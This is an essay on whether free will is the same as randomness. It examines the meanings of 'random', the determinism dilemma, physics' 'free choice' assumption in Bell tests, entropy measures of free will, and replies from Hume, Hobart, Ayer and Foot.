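# Is Free Will the Same as Randomness?

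## What would it mean for free will to be the same as randomness?

Free will is the power to choose among several courses of action in such a way that the choice is up to the person choosing. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what this power is and whether anyone has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes it as a significant kind of control over one's actions, and gives two common accounts of what makes an action "up to" someone. On the first, the person could have done otherwise, and on the second, the person is the source of the action. Many philosophers require both. Peter van Inwagen's *Metaphysics* (2009) pictures the ability to do otherwise as a road with forks. A person deciding what to do has free will if more than one fork is open at least sometimes.

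Much of the argument concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. Indeterminism is the thesis that, at some moments, the past and the laws leave more than one future possible. Compatibilists think that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Libertarians (unrelated to the political doctrine) think that free will exists and requires that the past and the laws don't fix some choices before people make them. Sceptics deny that free will exists, and some deny it whether or not determinism is true. Galen Strawson, for instance, argues that people act as they do because of how they are mentally. To be ultimately responsible for an act, a person would have to have chosen to be that way, for reasons they had also chosen, and so on without end.

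Many contemporary writers use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* notes this shift but does not adopt it. The question about randomness concerns free will itself rather than moral responsibility.

Suppose Alice has to decide whether to lie to a friend. She has a reason to lie, since the truth will hurt, and a reason to be honest, since she promised to be. The past and the laws of nature leave both choices open until she makes one, and she lies. Now suppose somebody tosses a coin, and the past and the laws of nature leave heads and tails open until it lands heads. (Real coins may not be like this. Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic (2016) point out in *Free will is compatible with randomness* that a coin toss is in principle as predictable as the motion of the planets, given its initial conditions. A device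 that responds to the decay of a radioactive atom would be a safer example.) In both cases two things could have happened, and nothing earlier made either inevitable. If there is no more to Alice's choice than that, her free will looks the same as randomness.

Alice obviously differs from the coin in that she understands her options and her lie serves an aim. Calude and his co-authors also point out that a person can intentionally flip a coin but cannot intentionally get heads, whereas Alice lies intentionally. It is harder to say whether these differences distinguish her choice from chance, because her reasons for lying and her reasons for honesty were both there beforehand, whichever way she was going to choose.

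### What "random" can mean

Comparing free will to randomness is less simple than it looks, because "random" has at least four meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "random", "chance" and "luck" have become quasi-technical terms in debates about free will that nobody analyses, and it would be better to argue directly about control and explanation.

An event may be random in the sense that it had an objective probability below 1, where the probability belongs to the situation itself and doesn't reflect anyone's ignorance of it. Even if Alice's lie had an objective probability of 0.7, it does not follow that the lie was random in a way that threatens free will. In *Probability and Randomness*, Eagle considers a skilled catch that had some genuine chance of failing. It is awkward to call the catch random, Eagle argues, because it was due partly but not solely to chance.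 Eagle therefore suggests calling a process random only if probabilistic laws are enough to explain at least some of its outcomes. Much of the dispute about free will is over whether Alice's lie is more like the catch or a coin toss.

An undetermined event need not have a probability. *Chance versus Randomness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes philosopher of physics John Norton's example of a ball at rest on top of a specially shaped dome. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment, in any direction, without a push. The physics gives no probability for when it will start. So even if the past left Alice's choice open, it doesn't follow that her choice had a particular probability.

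"Random" can also mean unpredictable, which depends on what someone can know. A chaotic weather system may obey deterministic laws and still be unpredictable, because differences at the start that are too small to measure lead to large ones later. Conversely, Alice's friends may have good reason to predict that she will lie, even though the past and the laws leave open whether she will. People are not perfectly predictable, but as the encyclopedia's entry on chance notes, it is incorrect to say that they act randomly.

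In a third sense, a sequence is random if it shows no pattern. Alice's lie alone can't be called random in this sense, because a single choice is too short to show or lack a pattern.

Finally, people call something random when it happens without a purpose. A facial tic is random in this sense, even though it may well have a determining cause. This sense of randomness most plainly threatens free will, but the definition of an undetermined choice doesn't imply that the choice lacks a purpose. For example, Alice lies to spare her friend, whether or not she could have told the truth.

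### Random processes and random products

Two of these senses need separating because people easily take one as proof of the other. In a random process, the past and the laws of nature do not fix the outcome. (Eagle's narrower definition also requires objective probabilities.) A random product is a sequence with no pattern, whatever process produced it.

A pseudorandom generator, the kind of program that supplies most computers with "random" numbers, shows that numbers can look random even though a fixed rule determines them. The program starts with a number called the seed and applies the rule repeatedly. A simple rule might be to multiply by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder. Starting from the seed 7, this gives 6, then 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and 14. The list looks jumbled, but each number determines the next, and anyone who starts again from 7 will get the same list. Odd and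 even numbers alternate, which makes this rule unsuitable for real use. The patterns in serious generators are much harder to detect. The Mersenne twister, for example, goes through $2^{19937}-1$ steps before it repeats.

The twister's output is not, strictly speaking, a random product. In the mathematical theory that the encyclopedia sets out, a sequence is random if no description of it is much shorter than the sequence itself, and a short program and a seed are enough to rebuild the twister's whole list. But a deterministic process, in which no step involves chance, can produce a sequence that meets this standard. One such process starts with a number between 0 and 1. At each step, it records 0 if the number is below one half and 1 otherwise, then doubles the number and drops any whole part. The recorded digits are the starting number in binary, and for almost every starting number they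 are random in the strict sense.

Conversely, a random process can produce an orderly sequence. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, and that sequence has the same probability, $1/2^{100}$, as any other specific sequence of a hundred flips. The philosopher Thomas Icard notes that a chance process may produce an object that is not random, and that there may be ways other than chance to obtain one that is.

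So we can infer very little from the pattern of someone's choices about whether those choices were determined. A deterministic process could produce a year of decisions by Alice that showed no pattern, and even if she lied nine times out of ten, each lie could have been undetermined.

It also limits what Calude and his colleagues achieve. They argue that philosophers should understand randomness as a feature of products, and that randomness in this sense is compatible with free will. They may be right about that, but the traditional worry is that an agent doesn't control the outcome of a random process, and they are much less reassuring about this. They doubt that objective chance is a coherent notion, and add that if it is, the outcome of a chance process seems as far beyond the agent's control as a determined one.

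### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The thought that free will is the same as randomness may stand for any of three claims:

(a) Randomness is enough for free will.

(b) Free will requires some indeterminism.

(c) An undetermined choice is nothing more than a random event.

Libertarians accept (b), but this does not commit them to the equivalence of free will and randomness, though critics sometimes treat it as if it did. Equivalence would mean both that whatever is free is random and that whatever is random is free, and (b) establishes at most the first. Suppose one atom decays at an undetermined moment and everything else in the world is determined. That world contains indeterminism but no undetermined choice, so a libertarian would call nothing in it free.

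One can therefore consistently reject (a) and accept (b), as Calude and his colleagues do. On their definition, a person chooses freely when at least two options are really possible in the circumstances and the person has full control over which to take. Indeterminism helps make the options possible but doesn't give the person control. A tossed coin, for example, has two possible outcomes but no control over which one occurs.

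Hardly anyone defends (a), though a famous result can give the impression that physics supports it. The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen showed in 2006 that, under three specific assumptions, if experimenters have free will then so do elementary particles, a result they called the free will theorem. In *Quantum randomness and free will*, the physicists Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2010) distinguish what a particle has from what a person is supposed to have. The particle has freedom but no control, and its "free will" is pure randomness. If they are right, the theorem gives no reason to think that a decaying atom settles anything the way Alice settles whether to lie.

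The live dispute is over (c). In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo presses the challenge that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined actions they count as free from openly randomized outcomes that nobody would count as free. If (b) and (c) are both true, any free choice would have to be a random event. Free will and randomness would still not be the same thing, because the atom's decay would be random and unfree. In practice, those who press (c) conclude instead that indeterminism cannot give libertarians what they want, because they think a random event is not up to anybody.

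### The dilemma

An ancient form of the difficulty arises for Epicurus, who taught that everything, including the human soul, consists of atoms that obey laws but now and then swerve slightly from their usual paths. Many readers have taken the swerve as an attempt to make room for free choice, but scholars dispute this. Most of the evidence comes from a poem by his follower Lucretius, and if free choice was the aim, nobody knows how the swerve was meant to allow it. Without swerves, the atoms' earlier motions would fix what Alice does. An explanation would have to show why a swerve in her soul should be her doing, which is not clear.

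In modern terms the argument goes like this:

1. Either the past and the laws fix a given choice, or they do not.
2. If they fix it, the choice is not up to the person who makes it.
3. If they do not fix it, which choice occurs is a matter of chance.
4. What is a matter of chance is not up to the person.
5. A choice is free only if it is up to the person.
6. So no choice is free.

Compatibilists reject step 2. The best-known support for that step is the Consequence Argument, which Carl Ginet and van Inwagen developed: if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past, and since neither of these is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. David Lewis replied on the compatibilists' behalf that it would be incredible if people could break a law of nature, but less incredible if someone who keeps a hand down is able to raise it, even though the laws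 or the past would have had to be slightly different if the hand had gone up. Critics object that this sense of "able" is too weak, because a person whose phobia makes it impossible even to choose to go outside might still count as able to go. Many compatibilists have accepted steps 3 and 4, following David Hume, who held that liberty is the same as chance if "liberty" means the absence of causes.

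Libertarians accept step 2, so they must reject step 3 or step 4. Which one they reject depends on what "a matter of chance" means. If it means only that the past and the laws left the choice open, step 3 is true by definition, and libertarians deny step 4 because they think an open choice can still be up to Alice. If it means that nobody controlled the outcome, step 4 stands and they deny step 3. An argument that uses the first meaning at step 3 and the second at step 4 is invalid. Using the dilemma against libertarians therefore requires a reason to think that openness removes control. Van Inwagen's rollback argument, which imagines replaying the same moment of choice many times, is one attempt to provide it.

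The physicists Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth argue that a probability rule excludes full control because it constrains how often each outcome occurs in the long run. They conclude that the "free" in "free will" conflicts with the "will". This inference is questionable, since a rule about long-run frequencies doesn't determine what happens in any single case. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor also disputes the assumption that free choices must escape statistical laws.

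A sceptic can accept every step. Van Inwagen accepts step 2 but believes that people have free will, so he must hold that there is a mistake somewhere in steps 3 and 4. He has said that he cannot find it, and he calls free will a mystery.

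## Is a random device with very many possible outcomes free?

The right statistics are not enough to make a series of choices free, because a random device can produce the same statistics. A lottery machine also has far more possible outcomes than most of the decisions people face. Some physicists nevertheless describe free choice by its statistics alone, that is, by how often each option is chosen or whether the choices are correlated with something else. If that were enough, any series of choices with the right statistics would be free, and there would be no mystery about how an undetermined choice can be up to somebody.

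### The "free choice" assumption in physics

In a Bell test, a source sends pairs of particles to two distant stations. At each station, an experimenter chooses one of two settings for a measuring device and records a result of +1 or −1. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for these results. Physicists use the test to find out whether the pairs could carry further properties, called hidden variables, that fix in advance how each particle will respond to either setting.

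Suppose they are, and suppose that nothing done at one station affects the other. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the results that the first particle would give under its two settings, and $b$ and $b'$ the results for the second. Then for every pair the quantity

$$ab + ab' + a'b - a'b' = a(b + b') + a'(b - b')$$

equals either 2 or −2, because one of the brackets is always zero and the other is 2 or −2. So the average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. This is a version of Bell's inequality. Quantum theory predicts averages of up to about 2.83, and experimenters have repeatedly found values well above 2.

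But no experimenter can measure all four products on one pair, since each particle meets only one setting. The four averages come from four different groups of pairs, and the argument works only if each group is representative of all the pairs. This is what measurement independence secures. Hall (2015), in *The significance of measurement independence for Bell inequalities and locality*, defines it as the absence of any correlation between the settings and the hidden variables. In symbols, leaving out how the experimenters prepared the particles,

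$$p(\lambda \mid x, y) = p(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the hidden variables and $x$ and $y$ for the two settings. Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, compare it to sorting apples into boxes at random. If half of all the apples are red, about half of those in the left-hand box should be red too.

Physicists often call this the "free choice" assumption, and some of them mean "free" literally. Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, quotes the Nobel laureate Anton Zeilinger, who considers the experimenter's freedom to decide what to measure essential to science. Without it, Zeilinger suggests, nature could determine our questions and lead us to a false picture. That would be a disaster, but to avoid it we need only settings that are unrelated to the particles, and things other than people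 can supply them.

As Hall notes, experimenters mostly let machines choose the settings, and nobody expects a random number generator to have free will, though tens of thousands of volunteers made the choices for a set of experiments in 2016. Laboratories have used quantum devices, pseudorandom programs, and light from distant stars. The process need not be random. Pironio (2015), in *Random "choices" and the locality loophole*, suggests applying a fixed rule to the latest million tweets with the hashtag #quantum, and argues that the resulting settings would be as convincing as those from a quantum generator.

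Bell had already explained why a deterministic machine could be good enough. Its output might depend on whether the millionth decimal digit of some input is odd or even. The output would then carry information about the input, but information so peculiar that it is unlikely to matter for anything else, including the behaviour of the particles. Waegell and McQueen quote a passage in which Bell expected a serious deterministic theory to provide variables "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand".

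*Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), which reports the experiments with volunteers, traces the word "free" more to mathematics than to philosophy. In mathematics, a free variable is one that comes from outside a theory's equations. The settings don't have to be equally likely. A generator that picks the first setting nine times in ten satisfies measurement independence as long as its picks are unrelated to the particles.

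Measurement independence concerns only how the choice of settings relates to the particles, not who or what controls the choice. Someone who chose the settings under hypnosis would satisfy it, provided that neither they nor the hypnotist had any connection with the particles. It would also be a bad requirement for choices in general. In a clinical trial, researchers assign treatments at random so that the assignment has nothing to do with how ill each patient is. A doctor who prescribed that way outside the trial would be dangerous, because treatment should depend on the patient's condition.

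A separate dispute is whether experimenters would lose some freedom if measurement independence failed. Allori argues that free will is irrelevant, since an automatic generator could choose the settings. Waegell and McQueen reply that this doesn't follow, because we can also define determinism without mentioning human beings, and determinism still matters to free will. They point out that in some theories that reject measurement independence, an experimenter who measured certain photons at one pair of angles could not have measured those same photons at another. On accounts of freedom that require the ability to do otherwise, this is a limited restriction on the experimenter's freedom. Hall is less worried, since experimenters cannot change the total energy of a system either, and nobody thinks this deprives them of free will. Waegell and McQueen are right that Allori's conclusion doesn't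 follow, but their point is about whether free will requires measurement independence, and satisfying that condition brings a generator no closer to having free will.

Conway and Kochen's free will theorem, which they used to argue from the freedom of experimenters to that of particles, invites the same reply. Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), suggests that "freshly-generated randomness theorem" would be more accurate, because automata throwing dice could replace the experimenters without affecting the theorem. Conway and Kochen had already objected to a similar idea in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008), arguing that somebody would still have to choose the random number generator freely, since a determinist could maintain that this choice was fixed from the beginning of the world. Their objection shows at most that something in the experiment must be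 undetermined, not that anyone must control it.

### Free will measured in bits

Georgiev (2023), in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, goes further than any of these physicists and puts a number on free will. Georgiev defines it as the inherent capacity of a physical system to make genuine choices between at least two physical outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, the amount of free will is

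$$\mathscr{F} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is Claude Shannon's measure of how uncertain an outcome is on average, and its unit is the bit. A choice between two equally likely options has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice certain to go one way has none. For a given number of options, entropy is greatest when all are equally likely.

For choices between two options, Georgiev defines the bias as the difference between the two probabilities. He calculates that a hundred choices contain 100 bits of free will if there is no bias. The amount falls slowly at first, to about 97 bits at a bias of 0.2 and 88 at 0.4, and then faster, to 72 at 0.6, 47 at 0.8 and zero at 1. At a bias of 0.8, one option has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so on this measure somebody who takes the same option nine times in ten has less than half as much free will as somebody who is equally likely to take either.

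Georgiev also accepts that learning reduces the amount of free will. If one outcome brings a reward, the system becomes more likely to produce it again, so the bias grows and the entropy shrinks. If the system has no relevant experience, or its experience is conflicting, the probabilities can stay near one half. If Alice comes to a fork in the road with no idea which way leads home, and is as likely to go left as right, she has 1 bit of free will. Once she has learned the way, she has almost none, although she is much better at getting home.

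Some calculations that are not Georgiev's, but use the same formula, illustrate how far this can go. In a lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49, the number of possible draws is

$$\frac{49 \times 48 \times 47 \times 46 \times 45 \times 44}{6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 13{,}983{,}816$$

All of them are equally likely, so the entropy is $\log_2 13{,}983{,}816$, or about 23.7 bits. Now suppose that Alice takes her promise to be honest seriously, and that the probability of her keeping it is 0.99. Her choice has

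$$-0.99 \log_2 0.99 - 0.01 \log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

She would have to face nearly three hundred such promises to match a single draw of the lottery.

| Case (illustration) | Possible outcomes | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps her promise with probability 0.99 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Alice keeps her promise with probability 0.01 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Alice tosses a fair coin to decide whether to keep it | 2 | 1 |
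| A spin of a roulette wheel with 37 pockets | 37 | 5.2 |
| A 6-from-49 lottery draw | 13,983,816 | 23.7 |
| A machine with 10,000 independent parts, each with two equally likely states | $2^{10{,}000}$ | 10,000 |

The first two rows have the same entropy because the formula depends only on the probabilities, not on which outcome each one belongs to. If entropy measures free will, a very reliable person and a very unreliable one are equally free. Alice would also have about twelve times as much free will when she lets a coin decide as when she decides herself and nearly always keeps her word.

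The number also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Someone who has bought one ticket may care only about whether it wins. If we count only winning and losing as outcomes, the same draw has about 0.000002 bits. And if a choice is undetermined but has no probability, like the moment when Norton's ball starts to slide off its dome, the formula can't be applied.

Entropy is still relevant to free will. Libertarians think that a free choice must leave more than one option open. If a choice between finitely many options has probabilities, zero entropy means that only one option has any chance of occurring. A libertarian could therefore use Georgiev's formula to rule out zero-entropy choices as unfree. But a choice doesn't necessarily become freer as its entropy rises, because more possible outcomes don't give a person more control over which one occurs.

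### What changes when a device has more parts

Georgiev would not accept the lottery or the roulette wheel as counterexamples, because on this theory only quantum systems make genuine choices. A grain of pollen jittering in water seems to move randomly, but its path follows from the positions and velocities of the particles around it, and the same is presumably true of lottery balls in a drum. A radioactive source avoids this objection. A counter that monitors a single atom for one half-life has an even chance of clicking, which gives 1 bit. Ten thousand atoms, each with its own counter, give 10,000 bits, and the number of possible outcomes has more than three thousand digits.

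Adding the atoms increased the number of possible results and made each one less probable. The machine is now practically impossible to predict, but it cannot compare the results, prefer one to another or correct a bad one. If an atom doesn't settle whether it decays, it is hard to see how ten thousand unconnected decays could let the machine settle anything.

This reasoning does not apply to brains. A brain also consists of parts that settle nothing, and adding enough of them evidently makes a difference, but its cells exchange signals, so what one cell does depends on what others have done and on what is happening outside the brain. The machine's parts cannot work together in this way, because they must be independent for their bits to add up to 10,000.

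Georgiev's own theory leads to a similar conclusion. When the quantum states of two systems are separable, meaning that each has a complete state of its own, Georgiev treats them as two minds with separate free will. Ten thousand independent atoms would then be, at most, ten thousand tiny agents with 1 bit each, and the machine would not be an agent. In this theory, parts belong to a single mind only if they are entangled, meaning that their joint state can't be split into a separate state for each part. In Georgiev's example of two fully entangled parts, each seems to have 1 bit on its own, but their results are always opposite, so the pair has only 1 bit. Entangling parts to form one agent therefore reduces the number of bits, which is supposed to measure the agent's freedom.

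Engineers also describe how much a system can vary by counting its degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which its state can change. A train on a track has one, since it can only go forwards or backwards, and a ship has three, two for its position and one for its heading. The human arm has seven between the shoulder and the wrist. The philosopher Daniel Dennett connects free will with having a great many degrees of freedom. The blog post *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020) quotes a conversation in which he puts the number that people have in the millions.

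Dennett, though, treats degrees of freedom as things to be controlled. The abstract for a talk at CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (2018) describes human consciousness as a product of the multiplied degrees of freedom that society calls upon us to control. Each new degree of freedom is another thing that can go wrong. A baby's arm has the same seven degrees of freedom as a violinist's, but the violinist has spent years learning to control them. The 49 balls in a lottery draw have 294 degrees of freedom, since each ball can move in three directions and turn about three axes, but the draw is fair only if nothing steers the balls towards a particular result.

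Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, and holds that it depends on neither determinism nor indeterminism. Causing something is different from controlling it. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but cannot correct its path after firing, whereas a drone pilot can keep adjusting the drone's course. In Dennett's view, unpredictability seems so attractive because we need to keep our thinking private from people who would manipulate us, and many philosophers have inflated this sensible wish into a desire to be absolutely unpredictable.

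The blog post does not accept that any of this is freedom, and describes the brain's weighing of options as a kind of "neural coercion". If that is right, people may not have free will. But that would give us no reason to attribute free will to the lottery machine, which doesn't weigh anything.

### Three conditions for a free agent

The philosopher Christian List has a more explicit test. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that an entity has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

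- **Intentional agency:** it can act towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

List explains causal control in terms of what would have happened in other circumstances. When a committee member votes by raising an arm, the intention to vote "yes" makes the difference if (i) without that intention the arm would have stayed down, and (ii) with it the arm would also have gone up in other, similar circumstances. The exact pattern of activity in the member's brain is too detailed to make the difference, since a slightly different pattern would also have raised the arm.

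The lottery machine fails the test of agency because it doesn't represent or want anything, and we lose no understanding of it if we describe it purely in terms of moving balls and probabilities. It cannot have causal control either, because it has no intention that could be present when a 7 comes up and absent when it doesn't. Its nearly fourteen million possible outcomes don't count as alternative possibilities for List, because those have to be courses of action that an agent could take.

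Having a million random parts would not make a machine free. List allows that we may have to regard a system as an agent when it is so complex that other explanations become impractical. Nobody could explain the behaviour of a million random parts one by one, but a few lines of probability theory describe such a machine very well, and attributing beliefs to it would not help us predict anything.

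List uses the conditions to ask what would give an artificial intelligence free will, and concludes that we should not look for indeterministic algorithms. The same system can be deterministic when we describe it in full detail and indeterministic when we describe it more coarsely, because many detailed states correspond to one coarse state and may lead to different results. List cares whether more than one action is possible at the level at which we describe the system as an agent. Many libertarians will find this too weak, because a coarser description that leaves several actions open does not help if the machine's detailed state leaves only one. This is the old disagreement over determinism, and neither side has to count a lottery machine as free.

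A free choice need not be unpredictable. List dislikes alcohol and always orders something else, so friends can predict the order, but List still chooses it, for reasons they understand. But not everything we can describe as pursuing a goal is free. We could say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, or that a chess program "prefers" one move to another. List does not attribute free will to either, because we can explain both at least as simply without these terms.

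By 1950, people sometimes described computers with a random element as having free will. Alan Turing reported this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, adding "though I would not use this phrase myself". The instructions for such a computer could include throwing a die and storing the result. Turing also noted that we cannot normally tell by watching a machine whether it has a random element, because a machine that uses the digits of π can produce a similar effect. If the die did give the machine free will, an engineer could remove it by replacing the die with a table of digits, and nobody watching the machine would notice.

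In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) proposes that an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another at random. For example, an agent that has to travel a few kilometres drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is nice. Occasionally a switch overrides this choice, and the agent picks at random from driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is.

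Sanchis concedes that an agent with only the random component would be irrational and erratic, which rules out the lottery machine. But it is not clear what the random component adds. When the agent sets out on foot on a fine day, its choice reflects the weather and its preferences. When the switch makes it drive instead, nothing it wants or knows explains the choice. It could just as well have stayed home with the same wants and knowledge. By List's standard, the agent had more control before the switch operated.

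### A source of variation inside the agent

Georgiev responds to examples of this kind by imagining that Alice and Bob each make a hundred unbiased choices between 0 and 1. Each person's choices look random to the other, and no statistical test will distinguish the two lists. Yet Alice does not find her own choices random, because she made them and could have chosen otherwise each time. Georgiev concludes that randomness is how free will appears to outside observers, and that freedom depends on whether the physical source of the variation lies inside the agent.

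Chess pieces have no free will, even though their moves seem unpredictable if we describe only the board. The variation comes from outside the pieces, from the players' choices. A pseudorandom generator has no free will either, since each of its numbers follows from the one before.

This is a sensible distinction, and it means that the entropy formula alone cannot identify free will. Two systems can have the same probabilities, and so the same number of bits, even if only one has free will. Georgiev grants that statistics cannot show whether a system is making choices, and says that this has to be determined from the laws of physics.

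But a random source is easy to build into a device. A robot might turn left at a junction if a counter beside a radioactive atom clicks, and right if it doesn't. At first the atom and counter sit on a laboratory bench and the counter signals to the robot by radio. Then an engineer moves both into the robot's chest. The probabilities stay the same, and the robot has no more control over them than before. If it was not choosing which way to turn when the source was outside, moving the source inside does not enable it to choose.

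Georgiev could answer that the atom is still not part of the robot in the sense the theory requires. In this theory, the conscious mind is the quantum state of the brain, and a single mind requires an entangled state that includes all its parts. An atom bolted to a metal frame would remain a separate system, much as the chess player is separate from the pieces. Georgiev also expects possibilities to become actual only above a certain energy. Experiments have yet to determine that energy, but it would be far above that of a single particle.

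These additions would exclude the robot, but they have little to do with control. Suppose engineers built a device that was entangled throughout, had enough energy, and produced a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. It would meet the conditions even if it had no aims and no information about what the digits were for. In Georgiev's view, its output would be a choice because every quantum state consists of conscious experiences, so the device would have a mind that produced the digit. Anyone who doubts that claim about quantum states would have no reason to see the device as more than a random number generator.

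The same difficulty arises for people, even outside Shabo's examples of randomizers in the brain. Suppose a man's facial tic depends on an undetermined event in one of his nerve cells. The source of the variation is inside him, but he still can't decide whether his face will twitch. Georgiev might say the cell lies outside the part of the brain that makes up the man's conscious mind. But the man may be fully conscious of the urge just before he twitches and still be unable to stop himself.

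## Why do compatibilists say that chance takes control away?

A man who can't stop his face from twitching gains no freedom if the twitch is undetermined. Many compatibilists think the same is true of choices, and that the more chance enters into a choice, the less control a person has over it. If they are right, Georgiev's formula measures something that reduces Alice's control over her choices.

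### Hume on liberty and chance

David Hume gave the argument its classic form in *Of liberty and necessity*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He first asks what it means for one event to make another necessary. We never observe a bond between the two, only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another, and we come to expect the second when we see the first. For Hume, necessity is just this regularity and expectation. He argues that actions follow from motives and character in the same way, and that we rely on them just as confidently. For example, a prisoner who wants to escape would sooner try to break through the walls and bars than try to persuade an inflexible jailer.

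Hume treats necessity as part of causation. An action without necessity would therefore have no cause, and liberty, if it means the absence of necessity, is "the very same thing with chance". He did not believe that anything happens by chance in this sense. The later version of *Of Liberty and Necessity*, in the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), gives the examples of a clock stopped by a grain of dust and an obliging person who answers peevishly because of toothache. Both seem irregular only to someone who doesn't know the cause.

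In *The same subject continu'd*, the next section of the *Treatise*, Hume distinguishes the liberty of indifference, which is the absence of causes, from the liberty of spontaneity, which is the absence of force. He thinks people want the second kind, and that only it is worth preserving. The *Enquiry* describes it as a power to act or not to act, as the will determines, which everyone has except prisoners in chains. Behaving erratically doesn't give people the liberty of indifference, because those who do something capricious to prove that they are free are still motivated by the wish to prove it. Hume also notes that most people deny that the mad have liberty, although the mad act less regularly than the sane.

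Hume's second argument concerns blame. An action is soon over, but the person we blame for it remains. If nothing lasting in that person caused the action, we have no reason to hold it against them, however terrible it was. A murderer would be as innocent after the crime as on the day they were born. Hume points out that we blame people less for what they do hastily than for what they plan, and that we stop blaming those who sincerely reform, which suggests that we treat an action as evidence of what someone is like.

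This is a good reason to think that blame requires a connection between an action and the person's character, but it does not show that the character must make the action inevitable. If Alice's dishonesty makes her likely to lie without guaranteeing it, we still learn something about her from her lies. Hume rules this out only because he defines a cause as having a necessary connection with its effect. In the *Enquiry* he offers to give up the whole controversy if anyone can define a cause without including that connection.

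### Hobart's demon

The American philosopher Dickinson Miller, writing as R. E. Hobart, makes this argument in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (1934). He leaves open whether determinism has small exceptions, but argues that any exception within our choices takes away some of our freedom.

Hobart argues that if we take away a person's wishes, habits and character, nobody in particular is left to do the choosing. He is replying to a libertarian who believes in a self that stands apart from its motives and chooses between them. To the extent that a decision has no cause, Hobart says, it does not arise from what the person is or cares about, just as it would not if a "freakish demon" had put it into the person's mind. He also compares it to having your legs suddenly spring up and carry you somewhere you would prefer not to go.

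Hobart also argues that chance destroys the ability to do otherwise, which libertarians value highly. I have the power to lift a lamp if it will rise when I grasp it and push upwards. Similarly, I have the power to choose something if I will choose it when I prefer it. So "Alice could have been honest" means that she would have been honest if she had preferred to be. But if her preferences don't determine her choice, she might prefer honesty, all things considered, and still find herself choosing to lie. If she then says beforehand "I can be honest", she can only mean that she doesn't know what will happen.

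Chance would reduce Alice's control if it came between her settled preference and her choice. Many libertarians can agree, because they don't put it there. Some put it earlier, for instance in which considerations occur to her, an idea Dennett has also explored. Others think Alice forms a settled preference only by deciding.

Hobart sums up the case by calling determinism "free will expressed in the passive voice". Believers in free will say "I produce my volitions", and determinists say "My volitions are produced by me". These sentences are equivalent, but neither means that the volition was bound to occur. Similarly, a tree produces its apples this year even if the weather, or pure chance, could have prevented it.

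### Determined or accidental

Later compatibilists present the argument as a dilemma. A. J. Ayer, in *Freedom and Necessity* (1954), asks how I come to make my choice. If it is an accident that I choose as I do, it would be irrational to hold me responsible. If it is not an accident, my choice presumably has a causal explanation, and we are back with determinism. Someone may answer that my choice depends on my character, and that I made my character what it is. Ayer then asks whether it was an accident that I made myself this sort of person rather than another.

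Ayer concludes that a man whose actions are a matter of pure chance is hardly responsible for them, but he allows that the man "may be free". If free will is defined as the power to settle which action one takes, this concedes too much, because nobody settles what happens by pure chance.

In *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (1961), J. J. C. Smart tried to define determinism and chance so that there is no third option. Determinism is true if a superhuman calculator that knew all the laws of nature and the exact state of the world at some moment could predict everything that happens afterwards. If there is anything it could not predict, the world contains "pure chance". On these definitions, libertarians cannot ask for a choice that is neither determined nor a matter of chance. But it takes a further argument to show that Alice can't control an event that is a matter of chance in this sense.

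Put as premises, the argument that Hume, Hobart and Ayer share is roughly this:

1. If a choice is undetermined, the agent's character and reasons do not cause it.
2. If the agent's character and reasons do not cause a choice, the agent does not control it.
3. A choice is free only if the agent controls it.
4. So no undetermined choice is free.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which moves from "not determined" to "not caused by the agent's character and reasons". Hume derives this premise from his definition of a cause. Hobart hardly separates the two ideas, and writes interchangeably of undetermined volitions and volitions that start "without cause". Ayer assumes that if an explanation shows an action was not an accident, it must imply determinism, yet earlier in the same essay he says that scientists sometimes account for events by statistical laws. Such a law might explain why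 Alice was likely to lie without implying that she had to.

Some libertarians would reject premise 2 instead. They hold that Alice herself can cause her choice, or that a choice needs no cause to be hers.

### Foot and Anscombe

In *Free Will as Involving Determinism*, Philippa Foot (1957) replied to Hobart and Ayer. She argued that when we say someone acted from a motive, we need not mean that anything determined the action. Usually we are saying what the person was aiming at. If Alice lied to spare her friend's feelings, that was her purpose even if she might have told the truth.

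Foot went further and denied that a motive of this kind could be a determining cause. Foot argued that someone who intends to do a thing must be ready to take the steps it requires, so the readiness is part of the intention and not a later effect of it. This argument is less convincing, because people often intend to pay a debt and never pay it. The intention and the payment are therefore different things, and one could cause the other. But Foot's reply requires only that Alice can act for a reason that did not make her action inevitable.

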